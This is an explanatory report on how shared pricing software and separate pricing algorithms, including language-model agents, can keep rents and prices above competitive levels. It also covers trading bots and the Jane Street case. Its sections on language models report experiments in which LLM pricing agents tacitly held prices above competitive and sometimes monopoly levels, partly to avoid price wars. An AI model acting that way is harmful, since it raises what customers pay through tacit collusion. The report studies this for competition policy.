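Suppose two similar buildings compete for tenants. Each lets 80 apartments at $1,000 a month, and each let apartment costs its owner $200 a month. If one owner raises the rent by $100, ten tenants leave, two of them for the other building. (Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that about 21% of the renters who leave one of the buildings in their data move to another one.)

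If one owner alone raises the rent from $800 to $900, that owner goes from 80 tenants to 70 and earns $63,000 a month instead of $64,000. The other owner gains two tenants and $1,600 a month. An owner acting alone therefore has no reason to raise the rent, but a vendor that maximises the two owners' total profit recommends the increase because together they gain $600. The vendor does the same for the other building, and both rents end up at $1,100.

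| | Rent | Apartments let | Monthly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each owner maximises its own profit | $1,000 in both | 80 in each | $64,000 each |
| The vendor maximises the total | $1,100 in both | 72 in each | $64,800 each |
| One owner overrides the vendor | $1,010 and $1,100 | 81 and 70 | $65,610 and $63,180 |

Tenants lose far more than the owners gain. In each building, 72 households pay an extra $100, or $7,200, and eight others have to live somewhere they like less. The owner gains only $800, because most of the extra rent replaces the rent lost on the empty apartments.

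A vendor could also arrive at $1,100 by mistake. Suppose it tries to maximise each owner's own profit, but estimates demand by raising both rents at the same time. Each building then loses only eight tenants per $100 increase, because the two who would have moved next door have no reason to. The program therefore underestimates how sensitive tenants are to rent, and calculates that $1,100 is the best rent for each building on its own. Calder-Wang and Kim list this kind of correlated experiment among several ways coordinated prices could arise without anyone coding them in.

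### Why landlords might follow the vendor

As the last row of the table shows, an owner who expects the other building to charge $1,100 can earn $810 more a month by charging $1,010. This incentive to undercut is the usual weakness of a cartel. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, argues that a pricing vendor is unusually good at preventing undercutting. A manufacturer that coordinates its retailers has to find out what they charge, but a pricing vendor regularly receives its clients' actual prices. The vendor can also threaten to stop serving a client who undercuts the others.

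The threat works only if clients would miss the software. If it forecasts demand so well that it is worth more than $810 a month to each owner after the fee, neither will give it up to undercut the other. If it is worth only about $200, the highest rent the threat can sustain is about $1,050. The same holds more generally in Harrington's models, where the more demand varies, the more useful the algorithm is and the higher the markup a colluding vendor can build into it. So proof that a program improves its clients' pricing doesn't show that it is harmless.

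A vendor may also act without any agreement among its clients. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington (2025) warns that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its clients' support or even knowledge. However, two of his models suggest that this wouldn't raise the average price. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022), the vendor maximizes its fee revenue, and a client will pay no more than the extra profit it makes by using the software. If the program recommends $1,100 to everyone else, an owner who doesn't subscribe can undercut them all, so a high markup makes the software harder to sell.

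The vendor does better by making prices follow demand more closely. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) analyses a market with many sellers who can reject the algorithm's recommendations. (Harrington discloses that a defendant in private litigation over such software had retained him, but not to fund this study.) The next table applies the paper's formulas to the figures above, assuming that every owner subscribes, cares a lot about future profits, and has buildings in as many strong areas as weak ones. At any given rent, a building in a strong area can let 36 more apartments than usual, and one in a weak area 36 fewer.

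| | Rent in strong areas | Rent in weak areas | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners can't tell the areas apart | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Each owner has its own good program | $1,200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| One vendor maximises its fees | $1,225 | $775 | $1,000 |
| One vendor maximises clients' total profit | $1,325 | $875 | $1,100 |

The fee-maximising vendor sets rents $25 higher in strong areas and $25 lower in weak ones than separate programs would. Tenants still lose overall, because the increase affects about 100 households per building and the cut only about 60. Owners would be tempted to charge a little less than the vendor recommends in strong areas and a little more in weak ones, but the threat of losing the software again deters them.

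An earlier version of the theory, Harrington's *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (2020), finds some harm to competition even when only one firm in a market subscribes, and more when others do too. All of these findings depend on how the vendor is paid. The 2022 model assumes a fixed fee, and Harrington notes that a vendor paid according to its clients' profits could effectively manage a cartel.

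### Rents in fifty metropolitan areas

Calder-Wang and Kim tested which of these descriptions fits American rents. Their data cover large apartment buildings in the 50 biggest metropolitan markets from 2005 to 2019, reaching 37,216 buildings and 7.2 million apartments in the final year. No public register shows which landlords use pricing software, so they compiled a list from conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles. By 2019, landlords used the software in a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments, and all 20 of the largest management companies used it.

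Ownership is so spread out that no single landlord could have much influence on a city's rents. The standard measure of concentration runs from near 0 for a market of tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. In Seattle, it is 61 for landlords but 2,796 for pricing software, well above the 1,800 at which the Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated. In Irvine, California, 72 of 78 buildings used the software.

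In 2009, during the recession, buildings with the software charged nearly 4% less than comparable ones without it, and they seem to have filled slightly more apartments. By 2015 they charged 2.7% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. Coordination can't explain the lower rents in 2009. The software probably responded to the changing market faster than other landlords did. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without it set their markups about 49% too high in 2009–2011 and about 29% too low in 2016–2019. So some of the later increase was a correction of rents that had been too low, which also costs tenants money but doesn't require landlords to coordinate.

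One test for coordination compared neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area. For every 10 percentage points of additional local share held by YieldStar, the buildings that used it charged about 0.4% more and had occupancy 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO, the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. If the software only helped landlords respond faster to the market, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more landlords adopt it. Strong local demand can't easily explain higher rents with lower occupancy either, because it would fill the buildings, but a rise in costs could.

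Rents also shouldn't rise with adoption if Harrington's fee-maximising vendor is the right model, because its average price doesn't depend on how many firms subscribe. (Harrington proposes this difference as a test for unlawful agreements.)

### The conduct test

Calder-Wang and Kim's main result comes from a test that allows for costs. They estimated, for ten cities, how many tenants each building would lose to every other building if it raised its rent. They then used these estimates, together with an assumption about what the landlord is trying to maximise, to calculate the cost that would justify a given rent.

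Suppose an economist sees the two buildings charging $1,100 with 72 apartments let in each, but doesn't know their costs. If each owner maximises its own profit, a let apartment must cost the owner about $380 a month, because with lower costs the owner would earn more by cutting the rent. If the owners maximise their combined profit, the cost must be $200.

Factors that affect only competition can help decide between the two assumptions. The number of similar buildings nearby affects a building's markup but shouldn't affect its costs. If the costs inferred under one assumption vary with that number and the costs inferred under the other don't, the second assumption fits better. Calder-Wang and Kim's test uses a more elaborate version of this comparison.

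For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same software. The test statistics were 2.67 for LRO and 2.93 for RealPage, though the paper's table gives 2.21 and 2.82. All four exceed 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. Treating all the buildings of a management company as if they had one owner did not change the result. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software.

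This resembles Eschenbaum's finding that separately owned Australian batteries that share a vendor can bid almost like one fleet. Calder-Wang and Kim infer coordination from rents, as Eschenbaum did from bids. They say they don't detect an act of coordination and can't judge whether anyone broke the law.

Errors in the adoption records probably don't explain the result. The data list each building's manager as of 2019, so some buildings count as early adopters even though a different company managed them at the time. Calder-Wang and Kim say this should make coordination harder to detect. A more serious limitation is that the test only shows which of two models fits better, and a third model could be the correct one.

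### Why one estimate is $25 and another $53

The paper puts the effect of coordination at $24.9 per apartment per month in 2019. The slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later give $53. Both figures come from the same table in the paper, but they rest on different assumptions about who coordinates with whom.

The lower figure applies if YieldStar's users coordinated with one another and LRO's users did the same separately. The higher figure applies if RealPage, which owned both products by then, had joined all their users into one group. Each product covered 13 to 17% of the apartments in 2016, the year before the purchase, and together they covered about a third by 2019. A larger group recaptures more of the tenants who leave any one building, so it has more reason to raise rents.

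The evidence supports the lower figure. RealPage says neither program had access to the other's database. For 2018 and 2019, the test of full coordination across all its users gave a statistic of 1.48, which is not significant, though the test did favour partial coordination. The paper therefore calls the $53 figure hypothetical, but the slides omit this qualification.

| | $25 estimate | $53 estimate |
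| --- | --- | --- |
| Who coordinates | Users of each program separately | All users of both programs |
| Share of the average rent ($1,798) | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Middle half of the local estimates | $9 to $37 | $20 to $78 |

RealPage's figures imply that its software covers about 4.2 million apartments nationwide. At $24.9 a month each, the extra rent totals $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper's figure is $1.5 billion. The calculation applies a 2019 estimate from ten cities to a 2023 national count, so the total is rough. It also leaves out any increases by landlords without the software, who can charge more when their competitors do. In 2024, the White House published a higher estimate of $70 a month per apartment.

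Even by the lower figure, a small effect on each person can add up. Few tenants would notice an extra 1.4% on their rent, and none could tell it apart from an ordinary increase.

### Full buildings, better information and overrides

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol object that full buildings leave little to gain from coordination. Suppose each building in the two-landlord example has only 70 apartments. Competing owners would raise the rent to $1,125, where demand just fills the buildings. A vendor maximising their total profit would want to let 72 apartments in each building at $1,100, but with only 70 available it would also choose $1,125. Tenants would pay the same either way, because the shortage of apartments already pushes the rent above the $1,100 that the vendor would otherwise choose.

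So coordination should matter most where buildings have room to spare. In Calder-Wang and Kim's data, about 93% of apartments were occupied on average, but some always stand empty between tenants, so the buildings may have been closer to full than this figure suggests. Their model allows costs to rise steeply as a building fills up, and its results still favour coordination. Also, if a lack of space were setting the rents, it is hard to see why occupancy would fall as more neighbouring buildings adopt the software.

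A different objection is that pooled information can change rents without any collusion. In the table of strong and weak areas, owners who can't tell the areas apart charge $1,000 everywhere. Once they can, tenants in strong areas pay $200 more, though each owner is still maximizing only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to separate the effect of shared information from that of collusion. Two of them also wrote the study that found coordination. Their method calculates the range of costs that could explain the observed rents under any pattern of shared information, as long as landlords don't punish one another over time. Rents outside that range would point to collusion, while rents inside it would remain in what the draft calls a "gray zone".

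This objection is harder to dismiss than the one about full buildings, because the conduct test compares only two models, and neither includes landlords who compete but have better information than before. Better information can explain why rents set with the software follow the market so closely. It less obviously explains why more apartments would be empty in neighbourhoods where many landlords share one program.

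Landlords can also override the recommendations, so a high recommended rent may not become a high actual one. Calder-Wang and Kim's tests account for this because they used asking rents, which already include any overrides. The 80 to 90% acceptance rate is weak evidence of coordination by itself, because managers would accept good advice about their own building just as readily. Overrides matter more for the theory, because a vendor has to keep its recommendations attractive enough for landlords to follow.

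### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol stations change their prices much more often than landlords, sometimes several times a day, which leaves less time for a person to check each one. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market*. They used prices published by the country's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, but didn't know which stations had adopted pricing software, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station sets its prices.

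According to Calder-Wang and Kim's summary of the result, prices rose after adoption in markets with two competing stations, but not where a station had no competitor. A station without competitors also benefits from better demand forecasts, so if the software raised prices only by improving forecasts, prices should have risen there too. They didn't, so the software more likely raised prices by weakening competition.

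The German study is weaker evidence about shared algorithms in particular. A structural break can show that a station has started to use software, but not which vendor supplied it. Two stations might use the same program, or different programs that have each learned not to undercut the other. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the German study, write in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands they discuss.

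### Programs that make the same mistakes

Sharing an algorithm can raise what customers pay even if the algorithm neither coordinates prices nor pools data. The earlier example of two shops with discount programs, which illustrated Jo and colleagues' result on matching errors, shows how much more customers can pay.

Suppose the full price is $10 and the discount price is $8, and bargain-hunters ask at both shops and take the lower price. If each shop's program wrongly denies the discount to one in five of them, they pay $8.08 on average when the errors are independent and $8.40 when both shops run the same program.

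Matching errors also protect each shop from losing sales through its own mistakes. With independent programs, four out of five bargain-hunters whom one shop wrongly refuses a discount can get it at the other, so the first shop loses the sale. With the same program, they find the full price at both shops and have no reason to switch. This helps to explain why a firm may prefer a less accurate model whose errors match its rival's. Neither shop considers the other's profit here, so a test for joint profit maximisation might miss the harm.

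## Do separately owned pricing algorithms also keep prices high?

Separately owned pricing algorithms can keep prices high, but they don't do so reliably. In simulated markets, they have often settled on prices well above the competitive level, and sometimes on the price a monopolist would choose. Other algorithms, or similar ones with different instructions, drive prices down by competing.

If separate programs can reach the same prices on their own, we can't conclude from high prices alone that one operator or vendor set the rents and electricity bids in earlier sections.

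### Programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard experiment. Two simulated sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. If each seller maximised its own profit in a single period, both would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about 1.92. With a thousand potential customers, each seller earns 223 at the lower price and 337 at the higher one. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

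Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by the *profit gain*

Δ = (*π* − *π*<sub>N</sub>) / (*π*<sub>M</sub> − *π*<sub>N</sub>)

where *π* is the sellers' average profit, *π*<sub>N</sub> the competitive profit and *π*<sub>M</sub> the monopoly profit. Sellers who earn 280 each have a profit gain of 0.5.

Each seller has its own *Q-learning* program, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less and less often as time passes. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

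new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

The programs typically reached profit gains between 0.7 and 0.9, although nobody had told them to cooperate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. The second program's price cut looks like punishment, which human sellers use to sustain tacit collusion.

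### Punishment or incomplete learning

A simpler market shows why researchers disagree about this. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a market with 60 customers who buy from the cheapest seller and pay at most 4. Prices are whole numbers, and sellers have no costs. Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each. If one cuts its price to 3, it earns 180 and the other earns nothing. At the competitive price of 1, each earns 30.

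Werner's most successful Q-learning programs learned a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. A program following this rule charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous period, and otherwise charges 1. A rival that undercuts it earns 180 in that period and at most 30 in the next. Over the two periods, the rival earns at most 210, less than the 240 it would earn by leaving its price alone.

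But prices can stay at 4 because neither program has learned to undercut. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, and both programs happen to charge 4 twice in a row. Each earns 120 the second time and raises its estimate for repeating that price to 18. If they stop experimenting now, both will charge 4 forever, because every other price still has an estimate of zero. *Learning to Charge More* calculates a lower bound on the probability of such an accident. The same accident can happen at a price of 1, so customers may pay the monopoly price or the competitive one, depending on chance.

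Calvano and colleagues later called high prices "genuine" collusion if punishment sustains them and "spurious" if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. Customers pay 4 in both cases, but if the programs don't retaliate, a new seller could charge 3 and take the whole market in every period.

The forced price cut is good evidence that the original programs do punish price cuts. But Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive results to programs experimenting too little. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) find that the results depend on the algorithm's design, particularly on whether it also learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices.

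Many learning algorithms end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested every pairing of seven standard algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, prices had reached the competitive range in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB and in five of the seven with it. When two copies of UCB were paired, prices stayed close to the highest allowed.

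Prices can take a long time to become competitive, though. Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods to settle in the competitive range, which is more than a year if sellers change their prices once a minute.

### Language models as price-setters

A language model can set prices without first training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that each model received prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 periods, and the notes it had written for itself. Neither had the demand formula or a way to message the other.

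The researchers compared two instructions to maximise long-run profit, with 21 runs each. The first also told the model to avoid undermining profitability. The second encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting the competitor can increase sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both instructions, but they were significantly higher under the first, where some exceeded the monopoly price.

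The models' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers went back to an earlier point in finished runs, replaced a model's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and continued the runs from there. Prices were then higher than in the original runs, so the concern helped keep prices high.

When Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the first instruction led to prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs and above the monopoly level in about 5%. With the second instruction, which differed by a few sentences, only 29% of runs had prices above the competitive level, and the average price was below it.

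Prices also depend on how a seller connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that models that set one price per period and saw every past price, including the rival's, could keep prices high even when the cheapest seller took every customer. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices.

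### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Sellers must care about later profits for punishment to work. In Werner's market, a seller who undercuts gains 60 once. If the rival responds by charging 1 from then on, the seller loses 90 in every later period. A formula from Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gives the patience needed to resist the temptation:

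*δ* ≥ 60 / (60 + 90*ρ*)

Here *δ* is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's, and *ρ* is the chance that the rival detects the cut. *δ* must be at least 0.4 if the rival always detects the cut, and at least 0.87 if it detects one cut in ten.

Keppo and colleagues then tested such differences with DeepSeek language models in Calvano and colleagues' market, with ten runs of each combination:

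| Two sellers | Price | Above competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one told to value only current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
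| Both value only current profit | 1.47 | about 0% |

(The pairs with Q-learning never settled, so their figures are for the lower price in the last period.)

Small differences in price lead to larger differences in profit. If both sellers charge 1.80, they get about 90% of the possible profit gain, compared with about half at 1.62.

With the newer GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. Making one of them impatient lowered the average to 2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one seller lowered it to 2.09. Customers benefited, but so did the sellers, because 2.31 drives away so many customers that even a monopolist would earn more by charging less. Differences between sellers can therefore reduce prices without restoring competition. A direct instruction to avoid collusion lowered two patient sellers' prices much further, to 1.04, just above cost.

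Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as more sellers enter, with prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level when there are three, four and five sellers. However, all three percentages use the competitive price for two sellers as the baseline. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter, so the next table recalculates it for each number of sellers, using the same demand formula.

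| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price the models charged | Above competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

When three sellers competed, they reached the full monopoly price. With five sellers, prices never settled, but even the lowest of their final prices averaged 15% above the competitive level. So the number of sellers matters, though less than the original percentages suggest.

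### Who gains when models differ

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers that ran cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. In these markets, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column measures how well customers do, from 0 under a monopoly to 1 under competition.

| Four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Customers' benefit |
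| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Prices can be high even when the profit gain is low. GPT's prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level, which hurt both sellers and customers. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, every Gemini seller's opening price.

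Mixing models had no consistent effect on prices. Prices tended to settle high in markets with Gemini because it started with high prices and stopped adjusting them after about 30 periods. Prices in the market with one of each model were close to competitive, and this is the only mix for which 20 runs give fairly convincing evidence of a change.

A seller that keeps its price up can profit less than the rivals that undercut it. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. The lower price gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time.

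This makes punishment an unlikely explanation for those high prices. If three sellers charge 2.05, the fourth can earn about 70% more profit by cutting its price to 1.50. Prices seem to stay high mainly because none of the models makes such a cut.

### Markets that include people

A person who competes with a pricing program sometimes earns more than the program's owner. In Werner's experiments, prices were always higher with two programs than with two people, but prices with one person and one program were about the same as with two people. Similarly, at the German petrol stations, margins in two-station markets rose only after both stations had adopted pricing software.

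Werner's three-seller markets were more competitive with one program than with only human sellers. When most of the sellers were programs, they could raise prices, especially against inexperienced people. Normann and Sternberg (2022) found that one program among three sellers raised prices, but the researchers had chosen its strategy, a form of tit-for-tat. The program's owner earned significantly less than the human sellers. Whether people knew they faced a program made no significant difference.

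*Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) paired people with a program in a market where sellers choose how much to produce and their total output sets the price. In the last third of 600 rounds, the program's median profit was 70.30 and its human rival's was 64.80, less than the 68.53 people had earned against each other in an earlier experiment with the same market. Pairs with a program also learned to restrict output in about half the time that pairs of people took.

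Real sellers can choose whether to use a program. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice with 300 people in Werner's market with 60 customers. One group could hand over all pricing for a whole game to Werner's win-stay, lose-shift program, a second could get recommendations from it and override them, and a third had no program. Everyone played five games of many rounds against changing opponents.

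| | Price customers paid, first game | Price customers paid, last game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No program available | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Can hand over pricing | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Can get recommendations | 2.1 | 2.2 |

By the last game, customers paid 13% less where sellers could hand over pricing to a program than where no program existed, and 29% less where sellers could get recommendations from one. When both sellers handed over pricing, they always charged 4, but after the first game both handed it over in only about a quarter of pairs.

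In the group that could hand over pricing, using the program helped the opponent more than the owner. A person who set prices against the program earned 95 per round and its owner earned 57, compared with 50 each when both people set their own prices. Many people exploited the program's forgiving rule: they undercut it at 3, charged 1 alongside it in the next round, and then undercut it again. This earned them at most 105 per round on average, less than the 120 they could have earned by always charging 4. Normann and colleagues conclude that these people preferred to beat their opponent, even if they earned less themselves. Being exploited gave the program's owners less reason to use it in the next game.

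Recommendations failed for a different reason. After a price cut, the program recommended 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. People often charged more than 1, so the program kept recommending 1 and the low prices lasted longer.

Many online sellers write simple rules instead, such as "match the competitor's price". *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people designed such rules on a dashboard. Most of the features tested, including warnings about price wars, made customers pay more, and prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. When language models designed the rules, models that reason before answering reached substantially higher prices than people did, and other models reached low prices.

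### Repricing faster than a rival

A seller can also raise prices just by being known to respond quickly. Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that when only some sellers have faster pricing technology, all of them can end up charging higher prices.

Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them €10. When both charge €20, each has 200 customers. A shop that adds a euro to its price loses 20 customers, 15 of whom go to the other shop. If both set prices once a week, €20 is the competitive price and each makes a profit of €2,000.

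Now one shop installs a program that immediately sets the best price in response to the other shop's. Whenever the slower shop raises its price by a euro, the program raises its own by about 38 cents, so the slower shop loses 14 customers instead of 20. This makes a higher price worthwhile for the slower shop.

| | Price | Customers | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow | €20.00 each | 200 each | €2,000 each |
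| Slow shop against a fast one | €21.96 | 172 | €2,055 |
| Fast shop | €20.73 | 215 | €2,304 |

Customers pay about 6% more on average. The slower shop earns a little more than before, and the faster one earns 15% more. Neither shop threatens the other, and the program doesn't have to weigh future profits or experiment with prices. Its speed commits it to responding to the slower shop's price, and the slower shop sets that price with the response in mind.

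### What joint control adds

Separate programs keep prices high most easily when there are few sellers, each can see the others' prices, and none discounts future profit too heavily. They also have to punish price cuts, or at least not try them. A single operator of all the sellers doesn't need these conditions, because undercutting itself would lower its own total profit. In Werner's market, if one owner ran both sellers, cutting one price from 4 to 3 would reduce total profit from 240 to 180.

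In Calvano and colleagues' market, adding sellers raises the price that one operator would choose, from 1.92 with two sellers to 2.10 with five. Separate language models, however, struggled to coordinate once there were more than three sellers. Faster repricing also raises profits much less than joint control does. A single owner of the two shops would charge €35 at both, and the fast program gets them only about 16% of the extra profit that this would bring.

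Separate programs can come close to the prices that maximise sellers' joint profit, so a test for joint profit maximisation can't by itself show who decided the prices. Comparing sellers that use different software in the same market helps. Calder-Wang and Kim's rental study found signs of coordination only among users of the same program. If independent programs had simply learned to avoid competing, there would be less reason for those signs to be limited to users of the same program.

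## How can one firm's trading bots disadvantage other traders?

A firm's trading bots can take money from other traders by reacting to news a few millionths of a second sooner. A firm that trades in several markets can also accept a loss in one to make a larger gain in another. But automation has made trading cheaper overall, and races between fast bots cost a small investor only pennies per trade.

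### Order books and market makers

Anyone trading on a stock exchange can post a price, whereas shops and landlords set prices that their customers accept or refuse. A trader who is willing to wait sends a *limit order*, such as an offer to buy 500 shares at £9.99 each. The exchange keeps it in the *order book* until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. A trader in a hurry accepts the best price already in the book.

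If the best offer to sell is £10.01 and the best offer to buy is £9.99, the *spread* is 2p. A *market maker* is a firm that posts both kinds of offer, hoping to buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.01 all day. A program now usually posts these offers.

### Races to accept an outdated price

Suppose the share is worth £10, and then news raises its value to £10.10. The market maker tries to cancel its offer to sell at £10.01, while every fast bot tries to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so even a tiny lead decides who wins. If the market maker and nine bots react equally fast, the cancellation has only a one in ten chance of arriving first.

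Market makers recover their losses to fast bots from everyone else. Suppose nine trades in ten are with ordinary investors, and the tenth is with a fast bot that has just seen the news. The market maker earns 1p per share from each of the nine investors and loses 9p per share to the bot. If it has no other costs, it breaks even, and the investors have paid the bot's whole profit without trading with it.

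Ordinary market data don't show these races, because a failed attempt to trade or cancel isn't recorded in the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including the failed attempts. Their data contain about 2.2 billion messages, covering 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

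Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares, but the average race was worth only about £2. The winner lost money in about one in five.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against outdated offers but had posted only 42% of those offers, so on balance they took money from the rest of the market.

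The winning firms seem to have won through speed rather than by using many accounts. A firm could improve its chances by sending the same order through several accounts, because the exchange's computers vary slightly in how long they take to pass messages on. In about 4% of races, the winning message had arrived after the first losing one. Aquilina and colleagues found no evidence of firms exploiting this, and guess that the exchange would easily notice.

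The races cost other traders about 0.5 basis points, or 0.005% of the value of each trade. That is about 50p on a £10,000 share purchase, out of a total trading cost of just over £3, and about £50,000 a year for a pension fund that trades £1 billion annually. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading would be 17% cheaper without the races. An exchange could achieve this with frequent batch auctions, in which it collects orders for a fraction of a second and processes them together. The researchers also estimate that the races have about $5 billion a year at stake in share trading worldwide, though they extrapolate this from nine weeks of trading in London.

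Small investors have gained much more from automation than they lose to these races. Replacing people on trading floors with computers clearly reduced the cost of trading, but most of the reduction had happened by the mid-2000s, before firms competed over millionths of a second. So the benefits of automated market making probably don't depend on the races continuing.

### Losing in one market to gain in another

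Suppose a stock index stands at 1,000. A firm buys £10 million of the index's shares, which pushes the index up to 1,010. The firm then makes bets that pay £100,000 for every point the index ends the day below 1,010. When the firm sells the shares, the index falls back to 1,000. The firm may lose £80,000 on the shares because it bought and sold them in a hurry, but it wins £1 million on the bets.

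The traders who took the other side of the bets assumed that 1,010 was a genuine price. Someone who saw only the firm's share account would see a losing trader, just as someone who saw only the fleet cars on the slow bridge would think the operator had chosen badly. If the shares and the bets had separate owners, the owner of the shares would have no reason to accept the loss.

Trading in two markets at once can also be useful. In *index arbitrage*, a firm buys an index's shares and sells contracts on the index when the shares are cheaper, which brings the two prices back together. A market maker that can offset its risks in a second market can offer a narrower spread. An arbitrageur's two positions are usually about the same size, so a rise or fall in the index hardly affects its profit. But the firm in the example has bet on a fall with a position about ten times as large as its shareholding.

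### The Jane Street case

In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of profiting in this way from the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025) concerns index options, contracts whose payout depends on the index's level on a set expiry day. SEBI alleged that four linked entities distorted the index on 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025 to profit from very large options positions (Kansal, *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, 2025).

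On one of those days, 17 January 2024, the group allegedly bought more than 43.7 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and futures in the first half of trading and reversed the purchases later, according to Punjab Kesari's *Jane Street Group penalised of over Rs 4000 crore by SEBI*. The European Corporate Governance Institute reports that the morning purchases sometimes made up over 20% of all trading in those securities. SEBI also alleged that the group used an Indian entity to get around restrictions on foreign investors, according to National Herald's *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days*.

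Jane Street made $4.3 billion trading in India in a little over two years, and SEBI called 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million) of it unlawful (Fortune, 2025). The firm disputes the findings and has described the trades as ordinary index arbitrage. In September 2026 it told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026).

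SEBI barred Jane Street from Indian markets but lifted the ban within three weeks, after the firm had put the disputed amount in escrow. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) shows that the instruction to the firm not to manipulate the market remained in force.

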